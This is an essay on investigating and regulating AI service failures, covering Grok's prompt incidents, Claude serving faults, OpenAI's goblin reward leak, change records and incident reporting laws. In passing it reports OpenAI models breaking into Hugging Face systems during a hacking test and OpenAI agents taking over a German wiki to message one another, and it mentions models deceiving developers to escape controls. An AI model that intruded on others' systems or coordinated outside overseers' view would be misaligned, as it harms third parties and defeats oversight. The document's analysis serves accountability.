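Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had bypassed its review process. Users spotted the replies almost at once, and xAI announced the cause within two days, but it didn't say who made the change or how the change was worded. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

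xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that anyone could review each change. Two months later Grok failed again. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to a separate piece of code on the night of 7 July brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI saw the problem the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

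To find the cause, xAI staff removed parts of Grok's instructions and checked how its answers changed. They traced the behaviour to a few lines, one of which told Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". xAI published this explanation on 11 July, three days after it noticed the problem.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history on GitHub. Anyone relying on that history to find the fault would have searched the wrong instructions. xAI was updating it by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

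Neither of xAI's explanations involves new weights. A bill of materials listing Grok's parent models and training data could have stayed the same through each change, and the G7 minimum elements don't specifically cover an operator's instructions.

Grok's behaviour could also change without any action by xAI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) in mid-July, the company said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A record of Grok's tools would show that it could search the web, but explaining a particular answer would require a copy of the search results.

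### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and early September 2025, users complained that answers from Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The cause was in the serving system, the software and hardware that run a model and return its answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three separate faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often chose lower-quality responses.

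Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) shows how long it took to diagnose faults in its Claude models. One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the root causes, over five weeks after the earliest fault began. It said detailed user reports had helped to isolate the faults.

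The faults were hard to diagnose because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Many users would have seen no problem, while others had reason to think the model had changed.

A fault like this can also escape routine testing. Suppose it lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on the requests it affects:

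fall in average accuracy = share of requests affected × 30 percentage points

If the fault affects 1% of requests, the average score falls by 0.3 points, which is well within the 1.3-point standard deviation of a nightly test with 500 cases. If it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 4.8 points, which the same test would probably catch.

The model's weights, parent models and training data could all have stayed the same throughout. The G7 list has an element for the software needed to run a system, but a correct entry wouldn't show which server answered a particular request.

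### Two accounts from 2026

Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026 about Claude Code, a programming tool that runs Claude models with its own settings and instructions. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about quality to three changes.

| Change | Purpose | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
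| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster restarts | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| New limits on the length of answers | Less wordy output | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

An investigator can use these dates to start sorting complaints. A complaint from 15 March could reflect only the lower effort setting. A complaint from 1 April could reflect that setting, the deletion bug or both. None of the changes would explain a complaint from 13 April, unless the user was still running an older copy of Claude Code.

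Even Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug when staff tried to reproduce it. The bug did not affect customers who connected directly to the same models, so two people using Opus 4.6 on the same day could have had quite different experiences.

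The other account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), concerns lineage. It investigates why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI found the source only after GPT-5.4, when an analysis showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward signal for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures.

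The habit of mentioning creatures spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone knew the cause. It suspects a feedback loop in which earlier training led models to write about creatures, and models then learned from that text. A bill of materials that listed model-generated data and named the model that wrote it could have revealed this route, but it would probably have left out the reward signal, which is neither a dataset nor a parent model.

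The goblins were harmless, but the company's investigation took about four months, even with full access to its own training data. A downstream developer would have had little chance of finding the cause.

### What a change record needs

These cases suggest that a parts list should come with a dated record of changes to the whole service. The table shows such a record for the length limits introduced on 16 April, based on Anthropic's account.

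| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, weights not changed |
| System instructions | Limits of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer, alongside other prompt changes |
| Filters | Not mentioned |
| Tools | Not mentioned |
| Serving configuration | Not mentioned |
| Stated reason | Opus 4.7 was too wordy |
| Evaluation before release | Several weeks of internal testing found no decline |
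| Evaluation afterwards | A broader set of tests found a 3% fall on one evaluation, for both Opus models |
| Reversal | 20 April, in version 2.1.116 |

A complete record would have "no change" where this one has "not mentioned", so readers could rule those causes out. Filters need their own field because changing them can alter a service's behavior as much as changing its weights. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

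The stated reason for a change helps an investigator judge whether the change worked as intended. Requiring a reason and an approver would also make an unauthorised change like xAI's easier to spot, provided the system refused to deploy a prompt without them. Evaluation results should cover changes in combination, because OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes whose combined effect was harmful.

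Some companies publish part of this record. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, used Claude Code to turn Anthropic's published prompts into a browsable history of what changed and when. However, the Future of Life Institute reported in the July 2025 edition of *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that the published version left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their frontier models. In November, it reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed none for theirs either.

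### How a fixed version name hides a changed service

A product name is a poor substitute for this record. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over about a year without changing its name. In the last week of April 2025, "GPT-4o" referred to at least three combinations: the old weights, the new weights with the old instructions, and the new weights with revised instructions.

Even if version pinning keeps the weights fixed, the customer may still get a different filter or a misconfigured server.

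A service could instead give each configuration its own identifier, computed with a hash function H:

c = H(weights, instructions, filters, tools, serving settings)

The service would attach the identifier c to every answer, and the company would keep a private record of what each value meant. A hospital could then report, without seeing the company's prompts, that its triage assistant began making mistakes when c changed on Tuesday. This would work much like the production identifier on a medical device.

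The server that produced the answer would have to supply the configuration identifier. If a central system assigned it, a misrouted request would carry the identifier of the configuration it was supposed to use, not the one it actually used. Large companies also run many experiments at once, so the identifier might change too often to be informative by itself. Customers would need a way to ask which changes affected them.

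### What incident reporting laws require

A change record helps only the people who can see it, which is one argument for making companies report incidents to a regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

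| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Identification of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The code asks for the model involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | No list of contents in the article |
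| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No explicit duty to give the version |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | Little more than a date and summary |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, already in force, includes a duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

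Article 73 will take longer to have an effect. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

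The draft guidance counts a broad range of problems as malfunctions. Hunton's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. But Freshfields explains that a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four kinds of harm in the table. FDA's rule for devices covers more near misses, because it includes malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone.

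The American state laws are narrower still. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident. Three categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in meets this definition, and object that a company often can't tell whether an incident qualifies until someone has investigated it. New York's short deadline, which FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* contrasts with slower European reporting, applies only to incidents that qualify.

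None of the three 2025 cases would clearly have triggered a report under the state laws. Grok's antisemitic posts are the strongest case for a report under the EU rules, because they may have breached laws protecting fundamental rights. Anthropic's serving faults seem to fall outside all four laws unless a bad answer seriously harmed someone.

Identifying the version is a weak point everywhere. The name "GPT-4o" would identify the model involved, but a regulator couldn't tell from it which of the week's three combinations was running. An unreleased model may have no public name. OpenAI said an internal research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55's duties apply only once a model is on the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch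 (2026) consider the break-in reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

An incident in spring 2026 shows how a reporting duty can work in practice. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using the site to message one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The European Commission later acknowledged receiving a report but wouldn't say when it arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to report "without undue delay". According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission had by November asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed in response.

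### Voluntary databases and selection bias

Voluntary databases collect incidents that no law covers. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review the submissions, most of which are based on news stories. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news reports automatically. These databases are useful for finding examples of a type of harm, but journalists seldom know which version of a model was running, let alone its filters or server settings.

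News coverage also favours failures that are easy to see. Grok made its offensive remarks in public, and programmers who use Claude Code all day quickly notice when it gets worse. If a triage assistant gave slightly worse advice to one hospital in ten, the problem might never appear in any database.

Developers' own accounts are also biased, because a company is more likely to publish an explanation once it has found one and fixed the problem. Several of the failures here came from instructions or serving software, but these may not be the most common causes. They may be easier to find and less embarrassing to admit than a fault in the training data. Readers may also doubt the accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses and doubted that it had fixed everything.

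### The case for FDA-style surveillance

Two research organisations have argued that AI regulators should learn from FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed that developers of foundation models should have to prove safety before release, that evaluation should continue afterwards, and that regulators should be able to examine the evidence directly. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasised that FDA's control over market entry makes companies produce information that would otherwise not exist. On this view, a regulator with similar powers could require the change records that developers now publish voluntarily.

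The 2025 incidents support part of this argument. Developers of hosted services already have data that device regulators lack, including how often the service is used and exactly when each change was made. OpenAI could see a problem within two days. A regulator that received failure rates for each configuration would have the count of uses that is missing from MAUDE.

The usual objection is that FDA's rules depend on a device's intended use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. ChatGPT helps people write code, plan holidays and talk about their marriages. A regulator can't easily say what level of accuracy would be adequate for all of these uses.

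This is a serious obstacle to approval before sale, but a smaller one to surveillance afterwards. Developers already describe how their models should behave. OpenAI said its published rules for models explicitly discourage the flattery, and xAI said Grok had departed from its "intended behavior". A regulator could judge a model's behavior against such statements. But a developer could avoid reports by promising very little, so the regulator would need some power to set minimum standards.

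Defining harm is harder because FDA's reporting system is built around death and serious injury, while a chatbot may give bad advice, spread abuse or encourage a delusion, often with no clear line between a poor answer and a harmful one. A loose definition is unworkable with so many users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 20,000 filed a report each week, there would be 25,000 reports a week, roughly as many as FDA received each week for all medical devices between 2019 and 2022.

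A regulator could avoid part of this problem by basing the duty to report on what the developer does, as FDA's rule on recalls and corrections does for device makers. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever a developer reversed a change, disabled a service or added an emergency instruction for safety reasons. It would probably have covered the GPT-4o update and both Grok incidents without requiring proof of injury. Developers might respond by describing safety fixes as routine improvements, and a regulator could check those descriptions only if it had access to the change record.
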